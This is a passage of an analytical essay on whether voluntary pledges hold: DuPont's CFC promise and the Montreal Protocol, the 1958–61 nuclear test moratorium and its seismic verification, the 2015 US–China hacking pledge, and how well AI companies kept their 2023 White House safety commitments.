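|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Predicted, but none measured | Promises to stop if evidence shows harm |
| 1980 | 16% predicted | Helps set up a lobby group against further regulation |
| 1982–83 | 2–4% predicted | Has stopped funding work on substitutes |
| September 1986 | About 40% measured over Antarctica in spring, cause disputed | Supports an international limit |
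| Early March 1988 | Strong evidence that chlorine causes the Antarctic loss | Declines to stop production |
| Late March 1988 | 1.7–3% measured over the northern hemisphere | Announces a phase-out |

Some companies that used CFCs, and American regulators, acted before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays. The timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* also records that the National Academy of Sciences supported Molina and Rowland's hypothesis in September 1976 but advised the government to postpone regulation. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out a month later anyway, and their ban on most aerosol uses began in October 1978.

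Smith estimates that DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. European governments rejected the American approach, so European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays, and American firms lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

Production soon grew again as demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam rose. By 1985 the world was making 2.28 billion pounds (about a million tonnes) of CFCs a year, around 30% of it in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* (1988).

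In 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a treaty that set no limits on CFCs, so a country could comply without cutting production. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987) noted that by December 1986, 28 countries had signed the convention but only six to eight had ratified it. The convention was mainly useful as a framework to which governments could later add limits.

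Also in 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. The natural level of chlorine there was 0.6 parts per billion. Benedick explains that chlorine had more than tripled with no visible effect on ozone, but the ozone collapsed once chlorine passed about two parts per billion. Satellites had missed the collapse because their software rejected such low readings as errors. Nobody had expected a threshold, unlike the players in the chip game, who at least knew that one existed.

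DuPont changed its position while scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes had caused the ozone hole. In September 1986 the company stated that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, but that scientists could not identify a safe rate of growth. It therefore thought it "prudent" to limit emissions worldwide and supported an international agreement to do so. It estimated that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years if producers and customers had the right incentives.

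Governments went further in September 1987, when they agreed under the Montreal Protocol to freeze CFC production and then halve it by the end of the century. According to Benedick, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels. A White House memorandum from that May, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Discussion at today's Domestic Policy Council Meeting regarding Ozone* (1987), describes the draft's scheduled cuts as subject to continuing scientific review. Governments set a schedule they could revise as they learned more, whereas DuPont had promised no action until the evidence was in.

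On 22 February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to honour its promise. The company's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. He repeated the promise but wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone had already declined over heavily populated regions and that CFCs were responsible. On 24 March Heckert told the senators that DuPont would phase out CFCs completely, but he gave no end date.

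DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, two decades after the advertisement. Smith reports that by then the company had cut its production for sale by 75% from the 1986 level and had been producing less than the Montreal Protocol allowed. DuPont argued that customers still needed CFCs, that the US government had asked it to continue, and that stopping on its own would be irresponsible. It had met its legal obligations, and its reasons for continuing may have been good, but it had not fully kept its 1975 promise, which made no exception for customers' needs.

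### Why DuPont changed course

DuPont's managers said they had simply followed the science. One of them told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The timing supports this account, since DuPont reversed its position nine days after the panel's report. The report also contained measurements for populated regions, whereas earlier estimates for those regions had been forecasts.

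But the panel's report cannot be the reason DuPont had supported international limits eighteen months earlier, when the company still saw no immediate hazard. Maxwell and Briscoe think this earlier decision was the real turning point and that commercial interests shaped it. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, and too many factories were making them. According to Smith, CFCs made up about 2% of DuPont's total sales, and its after-tax operating income from them was 1.6% of sales in the late 1970s and 3% in the early 1980s.

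Substitutes offered DuPont better prospects because it expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, and few competitors had the skills to make them. At five times the price, a company that kept only 40% of its old sales volume would double its revenue. Customers would not pay that much while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs to create a market for substitutes.

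DuPont also expected American regulation whatever it did. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) had sued the EPA and won a settlement that required the agency to decide by 1986 whether to regulate CFC production. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* argues that the settlement gave the Reagan administration a reason to want a treaty, because American companies would otherwise face restrictions that their foreign rivals escaped. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont's support for the protocol depended on assurances that European producers would not gain an advantage from it.

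Smith found that in 1986 and 1987 DuPont's research spending on substitutes, as a share of sales, was less than half the company's average. It reached the average only in 1988, after governments had signed the protocol, so it would be wrong to conclude that DuPont had substitutes ready and was only waiting for a ban. DuPont also missed out on some of the expected profits because electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of buying a new DuPont chemical, and Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs.

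In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) draws on Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) and gives much of the credit for the protocol's success to American companies that developed substitutes, as well as to the US government's aggressive role in the negotiations. This fits Benedick's view that the protocol stimulated research by assuring companies that the market for CFCs would shrink. Substitutes also made a treaty easier to accept.

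Commercial interests explain why DuPont was ready to leave the market, and the panel's report explains why it announced its exit in March 1988. Without its promise, DuPont would probably have made much the same announcement, perhaps somewhat later. The promise gave the senators a way to embarrass a company that valued its environmental reputation, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported, but DuPont denied that their letter had influenced the decision. One executive expected other producers to leave the market too, and wanted DuPont to announce first so that it would get most of the credit. A manager at its British rival ICI said it had long been clear that the most damaging CFCs would disappear.

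### How trade restrictions changed the incentives

DuPont's motives cannot explain why almost every country eventually joined the protocol. Many governments had little interest at first. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem" and needed a rich man's solution.

Scott Barrett, one of the economists who designed the chip game, emphasises the protocol's trade restrictions. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members and threatened to stop buying products made with CFCs from them. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), he argues that cutting CFCs remained a prisoners' dilemma but that the restrictions made joining the treaty resemble a coordination game.

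Suppose, for illustration, that joining an agreement costs a country 4 more than it gains from its own cuts, and that the trade at stake is worth 10 if it can trade with everyone. The country benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it joins, so without trade restrictions it is always 4 better off outside.

Now suppose that members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. If a share s of the country's trading partners have joined, it gets 10s − 4 by joining and 10(1 − s) by staying out. Joining is better once s exceeds 0.7. The trade restrictions therefore make it possible for enough large countries to persuade the rest to join by making a believable promise. But if joining cost 12 instead of 4, the country would stay out even if all its partners had joined.

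A threat to restrict trade works only if others believe it, since restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. In Barrett's view, treaty members had a reason to carry out this threat. If they cut production while trade stayed open, factories in non-member countries could make more CFCs and sell them to members. The threat worked well enough that members never had to restrict trade in products made with CFCs. When Russia later threatened not to comply, members hinted at trade restrictions and Russia backed down.

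Industrialised countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, but use was growing quickly elsewhere. In London in 1990, member governments also set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch away from CFCs, and agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Barrett considers such payments important because a threat against poor countries would otherwise look unfair.

The Montreal Protocol is poor evidence that voluntary commitments work, because countries stood to lose by staying out. Even with these incentives, compliance was imperfect. Between 2012 and 2017, atmospheric measurements revealed emissions of one banned CFC that nobody had reported to the United Nations. Researchers traced about 60% of the global increase in this CFC's emissions to eastern China.

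### Whether governments would have cut CFCs anyway

Countries had begun to cut CFCs before the Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) asked whether these early cuts required cooperation. They compared the cuts with Nash behaviour, in which each country does what is best for itself given what the others are doing. Theory predicts that if countries behave this way, richer ones will make larger cuts, roughly in proportion to national income. Murdoch and Sandler found this pattern after allowing for differences such as political freedom.

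If they are right, a government could meet the protocol's first targets by pursuing its own interests. Compliance would be high even though the early promises had almost no effect, as Downs and colleagues suspected of many treaties. An earlier version of the study, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), suggested that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

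Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion about the United States by comparing costs and benefits. Americans stood to lose so much from damage to the ozone layer that making the cuts alone would have been worthwhile, so the country did not face a prisoners' dilemma. Countries with less to lose might still have faced one, and the trade restrictions Barrett describes matter for them.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that most of Murdoch and Sandler's emissions data were estimated rather than reported. The estimates overstated the cuts, and the estimation method seems to have created an artificial link between cuts and income. When Wagner repeated the analysis with figures countries reported to the UN, the result disappeared.

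Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time could respond only to the information they had, which was the data in the original study. This is a reasonable defence of using those data to represent what governments believed about each other. It is less convincing for measuring how much each government actually cut, because that does not depend on what others believed.

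Even with perfect data, the link between income and cuts would be hard to interpret. Suppose one country uses 10 units of CFCs and a country twice as rich uses 20. If a treaty requires both to halve their use, they cut 5 and 10 units. The richer country cuts twice as much, just as it would if each were pursuing its own interests. Governments and companies may also have acted early because they expected a treaty, so some of the cuts before 1989 may have been due to it.

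Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the protocol did have an effect. The dispute is mainly about the early cuts. Murdoch and Sandler's result does not show that countries would have gone on to eliminate CFCs without the later agreements, the trade restrictions and the fund.

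### The cost of waiting for proof

A promise to act once evidence shows harm works best if harm appears quickly and stops when the cause does. Such a promise suited CFCs poorly because they stay in the atmosphere for decades, some for more than a century. By the time the Ozone Trends Panel reported, chlorine had reached three parts per billion. Benedick notes that holding it at that level would have made the Antarctic loss permanent. For the ozone to recover, chlorine had to fall to about two parts per billion, roughly its level in the early 1970s, when Molina and Rowland were developing their hypothesis.

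DuPont could have prepared for the possibility that its condition would be met. It had identified several possible substitutes by 1980 but stopped funding the research when forecasts of ozone loss fell. In 1988 it said it still needed about five years to test alternatives for refrigeration and build factories. The lower forecasts were a poor reason to stop work that would allow a quick phase-out later, although they were a reason to delay the phase-out itself.

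A clearer condition would also have helped. DuPont could have named an outside body to judge the evidence, stated how much predicted ozone loss would count and set a deadline for stopping. With a threshold of 10% predicted loss, its condition would have been met in 1980, but the forecast would have fallen back below 10% two years later. DuPont would then have needed a rule for when it could restart production. AI companies that promise to hold back a model if tests show it is dangerous also have to decide who judges the evidence, how much danger counts and how quickly they must act.

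Because the evidence was changing, the governments in Montreal arranged to review it regularly. Independent panels assessed the science, the available technology and the costs, and governments used their findings to revise the limits. The protocol originally covered eight chemicals and eventually more than ninety.

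## Pledges between rival powers on nuclear tests and hacking

Scientists can measure CFCs in the air even if a government hides the factory that released them. Military rivals often cannot check on each other so easily, and each has more to fear if the other cheats. Such rivals have twice relied on promises alone. From 1958 to 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, although no treaty required it. In 2015, the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking.

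### How the test pause began

In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Scientists disagreed about the danger to everyone else. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more cancer deaths if atmospheric tests continued, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test ban treaty) by Richards and Zavales (1996). The physicist Edward Teller, who promoted nuclear weapons, thought smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did.

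On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a long series of tests and the United States was about to start one, so President Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick. But the offer put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. Eisenhower proposed that experts first study whether anyone could detect a secret test.

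They met in Geneva that July and August and agreed that tests in the air and the sea were easy to detect. Both give off sound waves, and tests in the air also give off radio waves and radioactive debris. A deep underground test gives off only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

The experts accepted only one way of telling the two apart. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. After an earthquake, it should first move down at some stations. They had data from a single fully contained underground test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion of 1957. (A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT.)

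Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The Soviet delegation would not accept so many. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 stations on land, which its proposer expected to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events the stations could not identify. The Soviet side expected about 20 visits a year and the American side about 100.

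In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (Eisenhower, 1958), issued the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would extend the suspension only if there was a working inspection system and progress on wider arms control. Khrushchev disliked these limits but agreed to begin talks on 31 October. All three powers tested heavily in the two months before that date.

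The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after the talks started. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958), the president declared on 7 November that this "relieves the United States from any obligation". He kept the pause anyway, and the Soviet tests stopped. The condition in the American pledge had failed within its first week, but the pause lasted because each side still preferred it to resuming tests immediately.

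### Why underground tests came to look harder to detect

In October 1958, just before the pause, the United States set off eight more underground explosions in a series called Hardtack II. Only two, of 5 and 19 kilotons, were strong enough to help judge the Geneva system. Their signals were about 60% as strong as scientists had expected from the Rainier data.

Senior American officials discussed the results on 30 December, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian. A group of seismologists had concluded that the Geneva experts' statements about 5-kiloton explosions were more accurate for 20-kiloton ones. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, explained that detection had hardly changed and that the harder task was telling explosions from earthquakes. He also warned that further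 tests might raise or lower the figures.

A weaker signal matters because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as a 5-kiloton explosion.

Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, then calculated that a country could make a nuclear test harder to detect by setting off the bomb inside a very large underground cavity. An ordinary underground blast permanently deforms the rock around it. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would be low enough for the rock to spring back, and Latter estimated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A government panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent size was more likely, which would still make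 a 20-kiloton test look like a 2-kiloton one.

The Soviet delegates in Geneva asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. They eventually accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could make it work. Their doubts were reasonable. Chemical explosions in 1960 confirmed that a cavity muffles a blast, but by a factor of less than 300. The United States planned a cavity for a blast of only 100 tons and expected to spend a year and $3.2 million on it. By 1965 it had exceeded that budget and had not begun to build the cavity.

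Eisenhower responded to the new doubts in April 1959 by proposing to ban only tests that others could police, those in the ocean and the lower atmosphere. Khrushchev refused. In February 1960 the United States offered to extend the ban to underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which it estimated to be about 19 kilotons, with inspectors visiting perhaps 30% of unidentified events.

A quota like that can deter cheating without catching every test. If inspectors choose 30% of suspicious events at random, one hidden test has a 30% chance of being inspected, but a country that hides five tests has an 83% chance of at least one inspection (1 − 0.7⁵). A country that cheats would usually need several tests, because weapons designers seldom learn much from a single explosion. Moscow accepted the magnitude limit in March, but it rejected the quota and wanted a further moratorium on smaller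 underground tests.

### How the pause ended

In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959), published on 29 December, the president declared the United States "free to resume" testing from the new year and promised only to announce any tests in advance. Christian Herter, the secretary of state, wanted to continue the pause from week to week without committing to any period, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting*.

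France tested its first nuclear bomb, of 60 to 70 kilotons, in Algeria on 13 February 1960. French scientists had been part of the Western team at the 1958 conference, Scoville recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, but France had never joined the testing pause. Soviet negotiators later accused Washington of dragging out the talks so that France could do NATO's weapons research. Whether or not they believed this, the pause covered only three powers and could not prevent a fourth from testing.

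On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing. It set off more than 40 nuclear explosions in about two months, according to President Kennedy's speech *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962). One had a yield of about 58 megatons, the largest explosion anyone had produced. Moscow blamed the French tests and the crisis over Berlin. Resuming tests during the Berlin crisis fits Lipson's view that informal promises are least reliable in a crisis, but the crisis cannot be the whole explanation. In a November 1961 briefing to American officials, published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Scoville estimated that practical preparations had begun in the spring and that design work had gone on vigorously since 1958.

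Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of callously breaking the moratorium. The breach was less clear than he suggested, because Eisenhower had already declared the United States free to test and the original Soviet offer depended on Western restraint. But the United States had kept its pause and had promised to give notice before ending it, while the Soviet Union had secretly prepared a large series of tests during the talks.

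Most of the Soviet tests took place in the atmosphere, where they were easy to detect, so the breach had little to do with muffled explosions. The United States had been unable to monitor Soviet preparations and had made few of its own. It had not even let its weapons laboratories buy cable, in case that looked like a plan to break the pause. It carried out a small underground test on 15 September 1961 but did not test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed.

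The repeated prisoners' dilemma shows why a slow response matters even when everyone sees the breach. In the earlier example, where the rival responded after one round, restraint was worthwhile if d, the weight a party puts on the next round, was at least one half. If the rival takes n rounds to respond, the condition becomes

dⁿ ≥ ½,

so d must be at least 0.71 if the response takes two rounds and 0.79 if it takes three. A party that cannot restart quickly therefore needs a more patient rival.

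Kennedy considered keeping the laboratories ready but rejected the idea. He argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, worried more about preparations for tests than about the tests themselves, because even a formal treaty would not have prevented countries from preparing. A similar problem arises in Gan's model of a pause in AI development, where a country can keep adding chips without improving its models.

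Officials disagreed about how much the United States had lost. Seaborg thought the Soviet Union had caught up in some aspects of hydrogen bomb technology and perhaps moved ahead. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, doubted that the United States needed to match the Soviet Union in every respect, and Kennedy told the public that the tests had not given the Soviet Union superiority.

Without the pause, the three powers would almost certainly have set off many more bombs between late 1958 and September 1961, because all three had been testing intensively and the United States stopped with a series unfinished. But the pause only postponed some of those tests. The three powers and France together carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year.

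The way the moratorium ended also made a new promise harder to obtain. In March 1962, Kennedy vowed never to offer another uninspected moratorium. In January 1963 he delayed some underground tests during talks, but *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963) ruled out another indefinite pause and stressed that the United States was ready to resume at any time.

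### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

American scientists learned much about seismic monitoring in these years, some of it discouraging. In December 1961 they set off a 3-kiloton device in a New Mexico salt dome. Stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected it, and its signals were stronger than those from a 5-kiloton test in Nevada. But seismologists' methods placed the explosion about 130 kilometres underground instead of about 350 metres, so they would have classed it as an earthquake.

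Other findings narrowed the dispute. Better records cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and by August 1962 American officials expected only 10 to 15 of these to remain unidentified. Kennedy then asked for 8 to 10 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. If one of 15 suspicious events in a year were a hidden test, eight inspections would have a 53% chance of reaching it, and three would have a 20% chance.

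Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev moved far enough to reach an agreement. The Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy. In Washington, Teller and several members of Congress opposed a comprehensive ban, and it seemed unlikely to win the two-thirds Senate majority Kennedy needed, however many inspections he and Khrushchev agreed on.

In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without a moratorium on underground tests. The Soviet, American and British governments agreed on a text within ten days of opening talks. It required no inspections or international monitoring stations, because each government could watch for the banned tests with its own equipment.

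The Atomic Energy Commission had recommended something similar in December 1958, a treaty banning only tests that others could detect and identify. The president's science advisers predicted at the time that stopping only atmospheric tests would address public fears about fallout but do little to slow weapons development. Both predictions were right, as fallout dropped greatly and six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

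The ban also required the United States to give up fairly little. American strategy was moving away from very large warheads, which had been a main reason to test in the atmosphere. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that an extensive underground programme continued. Downs and colleagues would expect good compliance with a treaty like this because it did not restrict the most valuable activity.

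Monitoring was in fact much better than officials believed. American experts related an explosion's seismic magnitude m to its yield Y in kilotons by the formula m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y. Later measurements gave different formulas for different places:

| Basis of estimate | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| American view in 1960 | 3.9 + 0.67 log₁₀ Y | 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, measured later | 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y | about 10 kilotons |
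| Main Soviet test site, measured later | 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y | 2.5 kilotons |

The limit proposed in 1960 would therefore have restricted Soviet tests at that site to a small fraction of the size the US government thought it was allowing.

Seismologists also found a better way to recognise explosions. An earthquake produces much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than an explosion whose other waves are the same size. Researchers published evidence of this in June 1963, too late to affect the negotiations. Richards and Zavales report that roughly zero Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year turned out to look like a 5-kiloton explosion, whereas Romney had estimated 100 to 500. With so few false alarms, even Khrushchev's three inspections would have been enough for tests of that size, though not necessarily for smaller or muffled ones.

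Better science would not necessarily have produced a comprehensive ban. Scientists could estimate what share of tests a monitoring network would detect, but politicians had to decide how much risk of cheating was acceptable, and anyone who wanted to keep testing could always ask for more certainty.

Governments adopted a comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, but it is not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn their ratification, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that a Russian envoy this November urged nuclear powers to keep their voluntary moratoriums while promising a proportionate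 response to any test. The old concern that countries could muffle tests by conducting them in underground cavities has also returned. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) describes an American experiment meant to help detect such tests, which China allegedly conducts in secret.

### The 2015 promise on hacking

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to help its own companies. They also set up a hotline and agreed that ministers would meet twice a year to discuss cybercrime. They did not agree on inspections, a shared way to identify hackers or penalties for violations.

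The promise covered only hacking done to benefit companies, so both governments could go on hacking each other for military and political secrets. It would not have forbidden the theft of more than 21 million people's personal records from the US government's personnel agency, which American officials had revealed a few months earlier. If hackers copied the design of a jet engine, investigators would have to find out who had done it, whether a government was behind it, and whether the files went to an air force or a company before they could tell if the promise had been broken.

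By its own account, neither government had to change anything to keep the promise. China denied stealing trade secrets, and the United States said it spied only for national security. But American officials and companies believed that Chinese military units had been stealing commercial secrets on a huge scale, so in their view the promise would have an effect only if China stopped doing something it had never admitted to.

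The best-known evidence is *Redline Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. It had counted 262 network break-ins by these groups since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. Monthly break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

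This large fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye credited several other causes, including the exposure of Chinese hackers by security companies and the press, and pressure from the US government, which in May 2014 charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and a trade union. In April 2015 Obama gave the Treasury power to impose sanctions for hacking, and by late August newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi was due in Washington a few weeks later, and a senior Chinese security official flew there first to negotiate.

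Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them. Both efforts gave him a reason to stop officers from hacking companies for private profit, and at the end of 2015 he brought the military's hacking units under a new central command. He might well have done this without any promise to Obama.

FireEye's count is also a limited measure of compliance because it did not separate theft for companies, which the promise banned, from ordinary spying, which it allowed. If the promise had worked, theft for companies should have fallen by more than ordinary spying. FireEye also could count only the break-ins it saw. Suppose that hackers break into 60 networks a month and a security company notices half of them. If the hackers cut back to 20 but become careful enough that the company notices only a quarter, its count falls from 30 to 5, a drop of 83%, while actual break-ins fall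 by 67%. FireEye thought the remaining hackers had become more focused and calculated, and that 13 of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the promise.

CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to enter the networks of several American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the announcement. CrowdStrike blocked the attempts, so nobody could be sure what the hackers wanted.

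Over the next three years, American prosecutors linked hacking more directly to the Chinese government. In November 2017 they charged three people at a security firm in Guangzhou with stealing from companies including Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment, which the three allegedly hacked in January 2016. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government in that indictment. In December 2018 they charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a hacking campaign against more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, accused China of breaking its 2015 promise. China denied the charges.

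The promise probably helped somewhat for a year or two, because it gave Xi a public reason to restrain the military's hackers and gave Washington a standard to hold him to. But it came with a threat of sanctions, and the evidence is not enough to separate their effects. The later charges suggest that some of the hacking moved from the armed forces to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to catch.

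### What the rivals could see and what they lost

When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, the world knew within days that the pause was over. The hacking promise has no clear end date, because no single intrusion proved that Beijing had abandoned it, and the American charges came years after some of the thefts. In terms of the repeated game, q, the probability that a rival notices a breach, was close to one for atmospheric tests and much lower for the theft of trade secrets.

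Yet the test pause lasted only about 34 months, so being able to see breaches is not enough to make a pledge last. The voluntary pauses of recent decades have lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and countries have conducted fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. Monitoring has improved, with a network of about 300 stations built for the 1996 treaty. But the large nuclear powers also have less to gain from testing now, since they have proven designs and decades of test data, whereas in 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union were still learning how to fit powerful warheads onto missiles.

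How much a country gives up by pausing therefore depends on the pace of the technology. Seaborg wrote to Kennedy that weapons designers normally went from one round of tests to the next in about a year, and that by the end of the pause they had learned almost all they could from the 1958 data. Each further year without tests would have set them back more. Hackers change their tools much faster, but the 2015 promise didn't restrict tools, so new ones didn't make it outdated and mainly made breaches harder to detect.

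The two failures also led to different losses. The United States lost time and some of its lead when the test pause ended, and the Soviet Union lost its rival's trust and soon faced a new series of American tests. After the hacking promise failed, American companies lost designs and data, usually without knowing it at the time. China had avoided sanctions before Xi's visit, though complaints about stolen technology later helped the Trump administration justify tariffs on Chinese goods. The United States gave up little under the 2015 promise, so it had less reason than in 1961 to regret making it.

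Limits on AI training could resemble either case, depending on what governments promise. Satellites can find a large data centre, but outsiders cannot see which model its chips are training or how a company will use that model. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that critics of comparisons with nuclear weapons often make this point. A promise about the purpose of an AI system would be as hard to check as the promise on hacking.

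In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is more hopeful about rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips. The strongest nuclear monitoring systems have had no known major failures, and all of them grew out of weaker ones. Baker proposes that governments develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and start with a limited system that they can expand quickly. The history of test monitoring supports starting early. The US government spent about $0.7 million a year on seismology before 1960, and many times that once it needed to watch for Soviet tests. By the late 1960s, seismologists could do the monitoring that negotiators had wanted in 1963.

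## AI companies' safety pledges and what they did

AI companies' promises are usually harder to check than a promise to pause nuclear tests. Anyone can see whether a company has published a document, but few people outside the company can see how well it guards a model or how thoroughly it looked for the model's dangers.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, made the same commitments that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

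Four of the commitments dealt with safety and security. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and to share with governments and each other what they learned about risks. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

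The companies hoped the other four pledges would earn the public's trust. They promised to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version of the promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Read literally, it did not apply to a company's later models if they never passed that level. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Both were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

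### How the companies scored

Nobody had arranged to monitor the companies, so *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence in the companies' publications. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, the promise about risks to society became four questions about whether the company empowered its trust and safety team, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. A company earned a point only if the researchers found enough published evidence from before the end of 2024.

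The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). No other company scored above 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and OpenAI scored only one answer higher than Anthropic. Two researchers scored every company separately and at first disagreed on 24% of the answers, which the whole team then discussed and settled. The gap between the top six companies and the other ten is more informative because it averages 34 points, or about ten questions.

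The companies did best on identifying AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. That average is partly inflated because companies that made no audio or images got full marks, but the eight that did make them still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. On rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, the average was 34% and eight companies scored zero.

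Individual questions show a clearer pattern:

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| It reports what its model can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It reports what people should not use the model for | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Its forum shares information about risks | 7 |
| Its red-teaming covers every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
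| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team enough resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect threats from its own staff | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand AI's nature and limits | 0 |

Companies mostly kept the promises that required little of them or helped them sell their products. Wang and colleagues note that market forces already encourage developers to advertise what their models can do. Every company got the point for belonging to a forum because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

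### What public documents can show

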